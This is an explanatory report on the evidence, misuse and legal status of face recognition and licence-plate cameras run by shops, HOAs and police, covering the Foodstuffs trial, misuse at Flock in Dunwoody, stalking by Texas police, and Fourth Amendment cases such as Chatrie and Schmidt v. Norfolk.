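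The trial measured serious harmful behavior, including assault, abuse, and other aggressive or disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) reports that Scarlatti, an analytics firm Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that face recognition had reduced this behavior by 16%, or about 100 events. Scarlatti credited about half of the reduction to employees who approached repeat offenders, and the rest to offenders who stopped coming. A 16% reduction equal to about 100 events implies that the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625, and that each store avoided about four on average during the trial.

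Foodstuffs had first announced a larger number, estimating that 130 incidents of assault and abuse had been avoided. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* pointed out that the company had reported exactly 130 such incidents across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024. It seemed impossible for 25 stores to have avoided as many. The evaluation probably used a much broader definition of harm than the company's public statistics. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ the data that could have settled the matter.

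The comparison with the control stores also went wrong, because those stores became less interested in taking part and recorded incidents less reliably. The evaluation then switched to a non-random comparison of how outcomes had changed over time. Sagen cites the Commissioner's full report for these details in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties.

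A control store that stops recording incidents looks safer than it is, which could hide a real benefit of face recognition. But the missing records also make it harder to rule out other explanations for the improvement in the trial stores. Those stores had newly trained employees watching for repeat offenders, which could have reduced harm by itself. The trial did not show whether more guards would have worked as well. It also does not rule out displacement, since someone who stopped visiting a trial store could go to another shop that did not have their photo.

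### Alerts and mistakes in the trial

The system scanned faces almost 226 million times, including repeated scans of the same people, and issued 1,742 alerts. Employees approached the person in about half of these cases, or roughly 870. Scarlatti found nine cases in which they approached the wrong person, about 1% of approaches. Employees asked two of those people to leave. Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to staff failures.

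Foodstuffs stores confirmed 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts as matches, or 69%. The other 534 were not necessarily false, since employees may not have found the person or recorded the result. Foodstuffs said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time", but it appears to have counted an alert as correct unless someone proved it wrong.

According to the Commissioner's report, as quoted by Sagen, employees approached the wrong person or skipped the required two-person check in up to 13 cases. In another 104 cases, the notes were too unclear or incomplete to rule out a mistake. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures, which is the upper limit. The number of mistaken approaches is probably much closer to 13, but no one can confirm that from the stores' records.

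In April 2024, employees at a New World in Rotorua wrongly identified a woman as a thief and made her leave. iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition* reports that she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the facial recognition technology was discriminatory. The trial did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so nobody can tell whether Māori and Pacific shoppers were misidentified more often.

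### The Privacy Commissioner's view

The Commissioner, Michael Webster, concluded in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. In a passage quoted by interest.co.nz, the inquiry accepted that face recognition had made "a clear difference" in the trial stores, especially to the most serious violent incidents. It found the system highly intrusive because it collected every visitor's face, but judged that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level.

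The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) nevertheless recommends "a degree of caution" about the results, mainly because developers had built the software overseas without training data for New Zealand's population. Webster told RNZ (2025) that he expected Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and employees' responses.

His conclusion is credible because his office examined the evaluation and visited stores, but the office had also proposed the trial and relied on data the company had collected. The 16% estimate is plausible, but it comes from one chain with unusually strict safeguards. A shop that drops the second employee's check or shares its watchlist across the country may not get the same results.

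### What happened after the trial

Other retailers have expanded face recognition without publishing comparable evidence. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate cooperative, began a trial in three Christchurch supermarkets and cited the North Island result to justify it. It excluded teenagers from its watchlists, although it said they were the worst repeat offenders (Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*). By June 2026, the hardware chain Bunnings was using face recognition in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026).

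Woolworths New Zealand announced a trial in two Auckland supermarkets in December 2026. It said that incidents involving weapons had risen 360% in its stores over four years (News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026)). If the figure is right, its employees face a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether face recognition will help. A watchlist cannot identify someone who brings a knife to the store for the first time. The percentage is also hard to judge without the number of incidents, since a rise from 5 to 23 would be a 360% increase.

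In Britain, Sainsbury's says that 90% of the people its facial recognition system identifies do not return to its stores, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). That would be useful evidence if the company also reported how many known offenders do not return to stores without the system. Some would stay away anyway after an employee confronted them, and others might steal from a different shop. The figure also does not show how much theft or violence fell.

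### What a buyer could measure

An HOA should first collect at least a year of police reports from before the cameras go up, broken down by type of crime. It can then compare its results with those of similar neighborhoods without cameras and check whether crime moved to the surrounding streets. Car theft is a good outcome to track because owners nearly always report it. Reports of package theft may rise after installation even if thefts don't, because residents now have images to give the police.

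To see whether the cameras help solve crimes, the board could ask the police how each case ended and whether a plate record provided the first useful lead. For stolen cars, it should record how many were returned to their owners and how quickly.

A single HOA will have trouble detecting an effect. Suppose a neighborhood averages 10 break-ins a year. Chance alone would commonly produce anywhere from 4 to 16, while cameras that reduced break-ins by 11% would prevent about one a year. If 50 such neighborhoods pooled their records, they could expect 500 break-ins in the year before installation and 445 in the year after. That difference of 55 would fall just short of statistical significance by the usual test, because the standard deviation of the difference from chance alone is about 31. Flock has thousands of private customers and could organize a much larger comparison.

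Stores can measure more, because they have more incidents and control their own records. They should log the outcome of every alert, including mistakes, and track thefts and assaults the same way at stores with and without the system. Employees at stores without it may lose interest in recording incidents, as they did in New Zealand, so a chain should also use records that do not depend on their motivation, such as stock losses and injury claims.

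A large chain could test whether face recognition reduces crime by choosing at random which stores get it first. Sainsbury's had the system in 55 stores in July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). If Sainsbury's had chosen the order at random, it could have compared crime in the early stores with crime in stores that didn't have the system yet.

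## What has gone wrong, and who answers for it?

Nobody keeps a public count of how often HOAs and shops misuse their cameras. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279 plate-reader incidents by December 2026, but it is almost entirely about police. The institute draws on news stories and public records and defines most of the categories by what an officer did, so an HOA president who looked up a neighbor's car every night would probably never appear in the database.

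The known failures are therefore a poor guide to how well private owners behave. They are more useful for understanding how misuse is discovered, which often requires a victim who notices something or a log that an outsider can read.

### Owners who found another use for the cameras

Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs several New York venues, is the clearest American case of a private owner using a security system for another purpose. In 2022 it began using face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. That November, guards at Radio City Music Hall stopped Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer who had come to a Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was suing a restaurant business connected to the company, but she was not working on the case. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the company in January 2023 that the ban reportedly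 covered about 90 firms.

The software identified Conlon correctly, so better accuracy would not have helped her. She learned of the ban immediately because guards told her why they were turning her away. A remedy was harder to get. Lawyers from another firm sued, and a judge ordered the company to admit those with valid tickets, but an appeals court lifted the order in 2023.

No published case appears to show an HOA board member using plate records to follow a neighbor, but some boards have given the possibility little thought. In 2020, EFF described a San Antonio association whose representative, when asked about rules for tracking who searched for what, said it had not dawned on her that someone might misuse the system.

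HOAs have used cameras to punish drivers, including nonresidents. At Laurel Oak, a 406-home gated community in Sarasota County, Florida, a camera recorded a visitor's hatchback doing 39 mph in a 25 mph zone, and the association mailed a demand for $125, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *HOA or Big Brother?* (2025). Laurel Oak's fines go up to $200. The Florida statute the article cites caps fines at $100 per violation, though an association's governing documents may allow more.

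The Laurel Oak cameras were doing what the association had bought them for, and the sheriff's office called the fines a civil matter. A visitor who wants to contest a fine must go to a hearing before a committee of homeowners. If the driver refuses to pay, the association can ban the car, and if the driver owns a home there, it can seek a lien on the property. Suncoast Searchlight found similar programs in at least two other local communities. A board that bought a plate reader to catch burglars could also use it to fine drivers unless the board's policy forbids it, as the policy at Indigo Lake Estates does.

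Other HOA disputes have been about installing the cameras. In 2021 an Indiana homeowner sued the Claybridge association, alleging that it had trespassed on her land, cut down a tree and installed a camera there without her consent. In Coral Gate, Florida, a resident's initiative led to ten cameras being installed in 2018. A former resident told The Intercept that the organizers would not let anyone opt out. The neighborhood eventually got rid of the cameras.

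Sometimes even officials cannot identify a camera's owner, so people cannot complain to the owner either. In August 2026, authorities in Millcreek, Utah, removed a Flock camera from city property because they could not determine who had installed it or who could see its data. The Institute for Justice found that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, had the same problem with several Flock cameras that fall.

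### Flock employees and the cameras in Dunwoody

The Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta, in the suburb of Dunwoody, shares its cameras with the city's police. In December 2025 a resident, Jason Hunyar, began filing public records requests about the city's use of Flock. He found that the police had given other departments access to the center's cameras, which the city's system labeled "do not share". The police said that before they corrected the error, four departments had been able to see live video but not recordings, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody Flock contract deferred again over security and legal concerns* (2026).

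In April 2026 Hunyar reported that Flock employees had viewed the center's cameras. The city's logs showed that on July 23, 2025, a business development manager had opened cameras including "Gym Mendel – 1" and "Main Pool Right". On September 30 a Flock vice president had opened one labeled "Gymnastics". Both dates come from Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026).

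Flock confirmed the access but rejected Hunyar's claim that its employees were spying on children. It said Dunwoody belonged to its "demo partner program", in which cities let selected Flock employees show products to other police departments. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* pointed out that Flock had told customers on its website that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage". Flock also argued that Hunyar could discover the access only because the company keeps such logs and cities can release them.

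Flock's explanation of why its employees opened the cameras is plausible and consistent with the published log entries. Its claim to have had permission is weaker, since Flock says the permission came from the city, but the center owned the cameras. Flock says in its marketing that police can use private cameras only if the owner allows it, and an owner who agrees to help police solve crimes has not necessarily agreed to let its cameras be used in a sales pitch. The center did not answer Atlanta Community Press Collective's request for comment.

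After postponing a Flock contract twice, the city council unanimously approved one that April. It had negotiated new terms that bar Flock from training its models on Dunwoody's data and require it to tell the city about security breaches. Neither term would have stopped a salesperson from viewing the camera in the gymnastics room, for which the center has received an apology. To prevent that kind of access, the city is relying on Flock's assurance that it will no longer use Dunwoody for demonstrations and on the mayor's plan to tighten internal rules on who has access.

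Flock said that it would train employees to hold demonstrations only in more public places, "like retail parking lots". Many cameras in those lots belong to private businesses too, so a store that shares video with a demo partner city might still want to ask who will be watching. Cobbs (2026) reports in *Dunwoody City Council passes 2027 budget amid citizen AI concerns* that Dunwoody residents raised AI surveillance again when the council debated its 2027 budget.

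### Outsiders who got in

Dunwoody delayed approving its Flock agreement partly because Benn Jordan, a YouTuber from the Atlanta area, showed city leaders how he had hacked into Flock's camera system. Jordan told Axios that cities should get an independent security audit before they hire a surveillance vendor (*After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement*, 2026).

In December 2025, Jordan and journalists reported that at least 60 of Flock's movable video cameras were streaming on the open internet without a password. Flock called this a misconfiguration of a small number of devices and said it had fixed the problem. The same month, Joshua Michael downloaded Flock's device records, which required no login.

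A much larger breach hit Verkada, which sells cameras to schools, hospitals and businesses. In March 2021, hackers got into an administrator account and could view feeds from about 150,000 cameras until Verkada cut off their access. In a 2024 settlement with the FTC, Verkada agreed to set up a security program. It also agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty, but that was for its marketing emails, and none of it was compensation for the people on camera.

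A shop or an HOA can do little about this kind of failure. It cannot inspect the vendor's servers. It may learn of a breach only if the vendor or a researcher announces it, and the people in the footage are even less likely to find out.

Other outsiders have attacked the cameras. In August, NBC Palm Springs' *Savannah HOA Flock Cameras Raise Privacy Questions* (2026) reported that someone had cut down two plate readers an HOA had installed in Sweetwater Station, a Savannah, Georgia, neighborhood. One homeowner there said he was surprised to learn of the cameras. Dallas police reported 25 attacks on Flock cameras between March and July, according to The Waco Bridge.

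### Police who searched for personal reasons

Misuse by police is by far the best-documented kind. In August 2026, a Washington Post investigation found that at least 50 officers across the country had faced accusations, charges or convictions for using plate readers to spy on people. The Post soon confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

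Several cases that surfaced in 2026 were in Texas. The table draws on the Institute for Justice's lists and local reporting. Some entries are allegations that no court has tested.

| Texas police department | Reported searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lufkin | More than 10,000, for an officer's ex-girlfriend and people she knew | Indictment on 100 felony counts; the department disabled its Flock cameras |
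| Kingsville | 5,300 "for personal reasons" | Detective resigned during the investigation |
| Katy | More than 2,000, for an officer's former wife | Firing and criminal charges |
| Deer Park | 165, for one license plate | 10-day suspension |
| Pasadena | Number not given; the target was a female officer | Sergeant resigned |

The Pasadena department first investigated the sergeant in March 2025 and suspended him, but reinstated him that August, a council member told ABC13 Houston (*Pasadena police officer accused of misusing Flock camera, councilmember says*, 2026). A second investigation began the following January. In Katy, the misuse came out because the officer's former wife complained that he somehow knew where she was, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*.

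None of these accounts mentions private cameras, but the officers may still have used them. An officer can search every camera the department has permission to use, including those that HOAs and businesses have connected to the network, as FOX 26 Houston's *Texas has second most Flock cameras in the country raising privacy concerns* explains. If an HOA shared its gate camera with one of these departments, an officer could have used it to see when a former partner came home. Someone could find out by comparing the search logs with a list of the private cameras each department had access to at the time.

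Supervisors could have stopped many of these searches, but often nobody was checking. Until August 2026, only about a third of Flock's police customers used its automatic search review. In an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would require such safeguards, but "they haven't." In some towns, the police chief is in charge of checking the searches. The chief in Braselton, Georgia, looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to search logs described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

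Flock's new rules for police accounts should make this harder, but the company has announced no similar rules for store security staff or HOA board members who search their organization's records.

### Drivers stopped by mistake

In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 on a license plate as a 2. Officers held the innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Two months later in Morristown, Tennessee, a camera misread the letter O as a zero, and police pointed guns at a couple whose three-year-old granddaughter was in the car. The Institute for Justice includes both cases in its list of camera and police errors.

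Misread plates can cause a large share of alerts. Over two years, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts for cars it flagged as stolen or used in a felony. The camera had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,010. The cameras may still read most plates correctly, since false alerts can outnumber true ones even when errors are rare, as with face recognition in shops. Officers presumably caught most of the Roseville errors by looking at the picture.

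A correct reading can also lead to a wrongful stop. In Hercules, California, in 2018, a camera flagged a rental car that police had recovered but not removed from the hot list, and officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint. In San Diego, a Flock image led officers to mistake an innocent man's car for one at an attempted carjacking, and he spent nearly a month in jail.

Flock usually responds that an alert is only a lead and that officers must confirm the plate themselves before they act. Following this sensible advice would have prevented many of these stops, but it also leaves the police responsible for the camera's mistake. Courts have sometimes taken a similar view. In 2014, according to The Intercept, a federal appeals court sided with a woman whom police had held at gunpoint after an erroneous alert that nobody had verified.

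The database entries do not identify any of the cameras in these cases as private. But an HOA's camera can send police the same kind of alert, and the driver may never learn whose camera sent it.

### Who can read the logs

An access log catches misuse only if someone other than the user reads it. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* covers dozens of cases of stalking by officers. Most came to light after victims reported the officer, and internal checks first uncovered only a few.

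Public logs have helped some of those victims. In Milwaukee, two people discovered an officer's searches by entering their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects search logs from police departments. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in the sheriff's audit data, which led to a deputy's arrest over about 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date. Flock's automatic review also flagged a police officer in Shively, Kentucky, who had allegedly tracked his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to Morales of CNN.

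Nobody can run these checks on a typical HOA or shop, because open-records laws let the public see the records of government bodies, not those of private associations or companies, even if their cameras point at a public street.

The public learns about private systems mainly when their owners share data with the police, because the police then hold records that name the cameras, list who can use them and show who has. This is how Hunyar learned about the community center's pool and gym, and how EFF learned which Lowe's and Home Depot stores a Texas sheriff could search. An HOA that shares nothing with the police poses less risk of police misuse, but it leaves no public record if a board member abuses the system.

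Even police records are not always available. Police in Washington, D.C., refused a request for their plate-reader data, according to NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras*.

What people can do about a failure depends on their relationship to the camera's owner:

| Person | How they might find out | Who could stop it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOA resident | Asking the board or, for owners, inspecting association records | Board, or owners at an election | Complaint to the board, or a lawsuit |
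| Visitor to an HOA | A warning sign or a fine in the mail | Board, which the visitor cannot vote for | Hearing on a fine, or a lawsuit |
| Shopper | Store's privacy policy, or police records that name the store | Store | Complaint, or a lawsuit |
| Wrongly flagged person | Confrontation with store staff or police | Employee or officer who checks the alert | Apology or voucher from a store, or a lawsuit against the store or police |

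Wrongly flagged people at least know that something happened to them, but they may struggle to find out why, as Warren Rajah did after Sainsbury's ejected him.

Visitors are probably in the weakest position. A resident can embarrass the association's board at a meeting, and a shopper can shop elsewhere, but a home health aide who comes to the neighborhood for work may be able to do neither.

### The shareholder votes at Home Depot and Lowe's

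Shareholders, unlike shoppers, can press a company by putting a question to a vote at its annual meeting. In 2026, investors in both Home Depot and Lowe's asked for a report on the privacy risks of sharing customer data with third parties. In their proposal (IPJC, 2026), the Home Depot investors also asked what the company might do beyond complying with the law, and they singled out the Flock cameras in its parking lots.

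The Lowe's investors accepted that the company must obey lawful subpoenas, but argued that its data policies should serve its customers. PRI, a network of responsible investors, posted their proposal online. The proposal cited a report that border patrol agents had detained day laborers at a Lowe's in New Orleans in December 2025, but did not say that plate data had led the agents there.

Both boards recommended a vote against. Home Depot's board cited its existing internal governance. In a filing published by ICCR (2026), supporters of the proposal replied that this did not address the risks created by Flock's structure, which lets local police query the company's plate data. Wimbish accused both companies of wanting to hide whether and how they protect customers' civil rights.

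Home Depot's shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2026, according to Quartr's *The Home Depot (HD) Proxy filing summary*. At Lowe's, about 38.2 million votes were in favor and 380.8 million against, according to the company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. That is 9% support, excluding abstentions. At the same meeting, a proposal about plastic packaging got 18%, and one for an independent board chair got 20%.

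The result is weak evidence of what shoppers want, because large investors hold many of the votes and may have seen no financial risk or trusted the board to manage it. But it does suggest that shareholders will not soon force either company to disclose more. Even if the proposals had passed, they would have produced a report without limiting police access.

### Contracts, insurance, customers and lawsuits

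A contract can limit what a vendor does, as Dunwoody's shows. But Dunwoody had months of public pressure, log entries a resident had found, and a council willing to delay the deal twice. Council member John Heneghan said he knew of no other city that had pushed back so hard. An HOA leasing four cameras has much less bargaining power and may accept the standard terms. The people the cameras record are not parties to the contract, so they generally cannot enforce it.

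Insurance could help in principle. An insurer that expects to pay for privacy claims might require an HOA to limit who can search its plate-reader data, or to check its search logs every month. There is little public evidence that insurers do this. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and neighbors who don't discover that a board member has been tracking them won't file any. Some policies exclude privacy claims altogether.

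Customer backlash helped end Ring's partnership with Flock, but Lowe's has been harder to influence. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) sent the company a public letter with 40 other organizations and said it got no answer. It also said records showed that Lowe's worked directly with Flock representatives to give several police agencies access to its cameras. A boycott is awkward because the obvious alternative to Lowe's is Home Depot. The New York City Comptroller, writing as an investor, put similar questions to the company's board in *Letter to Lowe’s Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* and asked it to commission an independent review and publish the results.

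Lawsuits are slower, but they can force a company to hand over documents. Class Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists ten named plaintiffs suing Flock in a proposed class action in California, and Home Depot faces a proposed class action over its parking-lot cameras. The Institute for Justice's suit against Norfolk, Virginia, produced records of 230,000 police searches over two years. Nearly a third gave only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason, and one officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

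Open-records laws do not apply to an HOA or a retailer, but a court can order either one to produce the same kind of records. Before that can happen, somebody has to suspect misuse, find a law that the HOA or retailer may have broken, and pay a lawyer or persuade one to take the case.

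## Do constitutional limits apply when a private party does the watching?

A driver who thinks an HOA has been tracking their car can rarely sue the association under the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, but it restrains only the government and those acting for it. A board member who looks up a neighbor's car every night out of jealousy may break the association's rules or a state law, but probably does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

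The Constitution matters more once the police use the same records. A court then has to decide whether the HOA was acting for the government when it recorded the car, and whether an officer's lookup is itself a search. Private ownership of the camera helps the police on the first question but does not settle the second. In its two leading cases on phone location records, the Supreme Court found that the police had conducted a search even though private companies held the data.

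### The private search doctrine

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). After a company dismissed one of its executives, its representatives broke into his office, forced open his safes and took his papers. Some of the papers reached the Justice Department, and the Court let prosecutors use them because no federal official had taken part in the theft. The executive could still sue the people who had stolen from him.

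*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) limited how far the police can go in searching what a private party gives them. FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent looked inside without a warrant and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Court held that the agent could look at what the employees had already found, but that any further invasion of privacy needed its own justification. The Court allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

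### When a private party acts for the government

The police cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by getting someone else to do the searching. Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated this rule in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), quoting *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). A private search counts as the government's if the private party "acted as an instrument or agent of the Government".

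*Skinner* concerned drug and alcohol tests that railroads gave their employees. Federal rules required some tests and permitted others. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional ones, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them done and claimed a right to the results. A private party can therefore become the government's agent even if the government doesn't order it to search.

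To decide whether a private party acted as the government's agent, many lower courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own reasons. Courts can be reluctant to find that a private party was an agent. In *United States v. Jarrett* (2003), a hacker broke into a man's computer and sent the police evidence of child abuse. An FBI agent had thanked the hacker for an earlier tip and invited him to get in touch if he had more. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that this did not make the hacker the government's agent.

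### Three invented cases

Suppose an HOA has plate readers at its gates. After a burglary, its manager finds a suspicious van in the records and emails one clip to a detective. This is close to the FedEx case, because the HOA recorded the van for its own purposes and the detective sees only what the manager saw. The van's driver would have almost no chance of keeping the clip out of court. The result would probably be the same if the detective had asked for the clip, since the HOA can choose to hand over its own recording.

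A second HOA lets officers search its camera records whenever they like. It still records cars for its own reasons, so a court would probably not call it an agent of the police. But *Jacobsen* helps the police less here, because officers can search thousands of records that nobody at the HOA has opened. The police would have to rely on the HOA's consent or argue that looking up a plate is not a search. Consent is a strong argument if the records are simply the HOA's property, but a weaker one if drivers have their own privacy interest in where they have been, which the HOA may have no power to waive.

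A third HOA buys cameras at the request of the police, and the city pays. Under *Skinner*, a driver would have a strong argument that this HOA is a government agent, especially if the police chose the locations or made access a condition of the money. The city could reply that the HOA also wanted to stop burglaries. The grants in Rancho Palos Verdes, California, came close to this arrangement, since HOAs that took them had to let the sheriff's department download their data.

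Even if the driver won that argument, the HOA's cameras would only be treated like police cameras, and most courts let the police run plate readers on public roads without a warrant. The driver would still have to show that recording the car or looking up its history counted as a search.

### Is a plate-reader network like phone tracking?

The best precedent for drivers is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The records gave his approximate position an average of 101 times a day. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. It was particularly concerned that police could cheaply retrace the past movements of almost anyone, including people they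 hadn't suspected at the time.

A large network of plate readers shares those last features. On its case page for *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the ACLU argues that these systems combine location records, including those of people not suspected of any crime, into sprawling, interconnected databases. Drivers can also point to *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which five justices agreed that long-term GPS tracking of a car was a search, even on public roads.

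The police side relies on an older case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court found no search because anyone could have watched the car on the road. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites *Knotts* and says that the company's alerts "do not provide continuous following". The law requires drivers to display their plates, and a fixed camera records only a moment at one place. It does not show whether the driver then went to a doctor or a shoe store, unless it is outside one of them.

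The reply is persuasive for four cameras at a gate, but less so for 80,000 across the country. Massachusetts' highest court drew this distinction in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). It found no search when police used four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod, but said that enough cameras in enough places would invade drivers' reasonable expectation of privacy. An HOA's readers could therefore matter even if they reveal little by themselves, because they add to the network that officers can search.

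### The Norfolk case

The main civil case testing Flock's cameras is in Norfolk, Virginia, where police lease more than 170 of them. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. The cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Arrington's 325 times, according to WHRO (2026).

Judge Mark Davis had let the suit proceed, but on January 27, 2026, after reviewing the evidence, he ruled for the city. He found that the cameras recorded cars only at fixed points on public roads, so they did not capture the whole of a driver's movements. He also addressed when a network would become too intrusive, writing that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today".

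In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), the judge for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia agreed with other judges that the result could change as cameras become more numerous and more capable. A city that keeps adding cameras therefore can't assume the ruling will continue to protect it.

The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer, set out their case in April in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026). The appeal was still pending in October, according to Smalley's *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (2026). By then the Supreme Court had changed the law the Fourth Circuit must apply (WV MetroNews, *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?*, 2026).

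### What the Chatrie decision changes

*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service typically recorded a phone's position every two minutes. Police obtained two hours of movements for some of the phones, including Okello Chatrie's.

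On June 29, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The government had argued that two hours of data was too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected any exemption for short periods. She reasoned that a short extract is still intrusive if officers can choose it from a database covering nearly all of a person's movements. The police can no longer be confident that a brief lookup falls outside the Fourth Amendment, though they can still argue that a plate-reader database covers far less of a person's life than a phone does.

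The majority also rejected the argument that Chatrie had lost his privacy by sharing the data with Google. Drivers have a stronger case on this point, because Google's users at least turn the service on, while a driver who passes an HOA's camera has agreed to nothing and may not know it is there.

But the decision also gives the police a useful argument. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the officers in that case had followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Plate readers do not track people into such places, and the holding is limited to phone location data.

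Drivers would probably find it hard to win the vote of Gorsuch, the sixth justice. He thought the data was protected because it was Chatrie's own property, and stressed that Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. A driver can't do any of those things with an HOA's records.

### Courts since Chatrie

The first major ruling to apply *Chatrie* to plate readers came from Oklahoma on October 1, 2026. A Tulsa County deputy had searched Flock for Melisa Kyle's car, mainly because it had California plates, and found more than 50 sightings over a month in several states. He later searched the car and found methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search was unconstitutional and threw out the evidence. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Smalley that this was the first time a court had said that some plate-reader searches require a warrant.

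Most rulings have gone the other way. The day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a suit that challenged San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) describes that result as much more typical. In March, before *Chatrie*, the Fifth Circuit held that using a plate reader was not a search, in an opinion by Judge Jerry Smith (2026).

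In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that Flock's database offers only "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). An Ohio court also sided with the police (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*).

The number of sightings alone does not explain the split. The table shows roughly how often each system recorded a person or car. The *Bowers* figures come from a federal court opinion excerpted in the legal blog post *N.D.Ohio*.

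| Case | Data | Records per day | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatrie* | Google Location History | About 720 | Yes |
| *Carpenter* | Phone connections to cell sites | 101 | Yes |
| *Schmidt v. Norfolk* | Schmidt's car, 475 sightings in 4.5 months | 3.5 | No, on appeal |
| *Kyle* | More than 50 sightings in a month | At least 1.6 | Yes |
| *Bowers* | 106 sightings in 4.5 months | 0.8 | No |

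Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt about twice as often as Flock's network recorded Kyle, yet Schmidt lost and Kyle won. *Chatrie* came between the two rulings, which may partly explain the different outcomes. Hill was also more concerned about what the network allows officers to do than about how complete Kyle's record was. Lewis thought a court should judge the system as it works now, not as it might work in the future.

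Law professor Tokson argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (November 2026) that recent federal and state cases point toward the cameras being unconstitutional. That seems premature, since Lewis's ruling came two weeks later and trial judges do not bind one another. But even some judges who rule for the police have doubts. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called a warrantless plate-reader search a "close and difficult" question in *United States v. Sturdivant*.

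The Fourth Circuit's decision will carry more weight, and it is hard to predict. The Fourth Circuit's judges split 7–7 on whether the police had conducted a search in *Chatrie*, before that case reached the Supreme Court.

### Has a court ruled on private plate records?

No appeals court appears to have decided whether police need a warrant to search plate records from an HOA's or a store's cameras. The closest case is probably *United States v. Yang* (2020), in which a postal inspector investigating mail theft searched a Vigilant database that included plate reads from private repossession vehicles. The Ninth Circuit held that the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his rental car's past locations because he had kept the car after the rental period ended. One judge would have gone further and held that the lookup was not a search.

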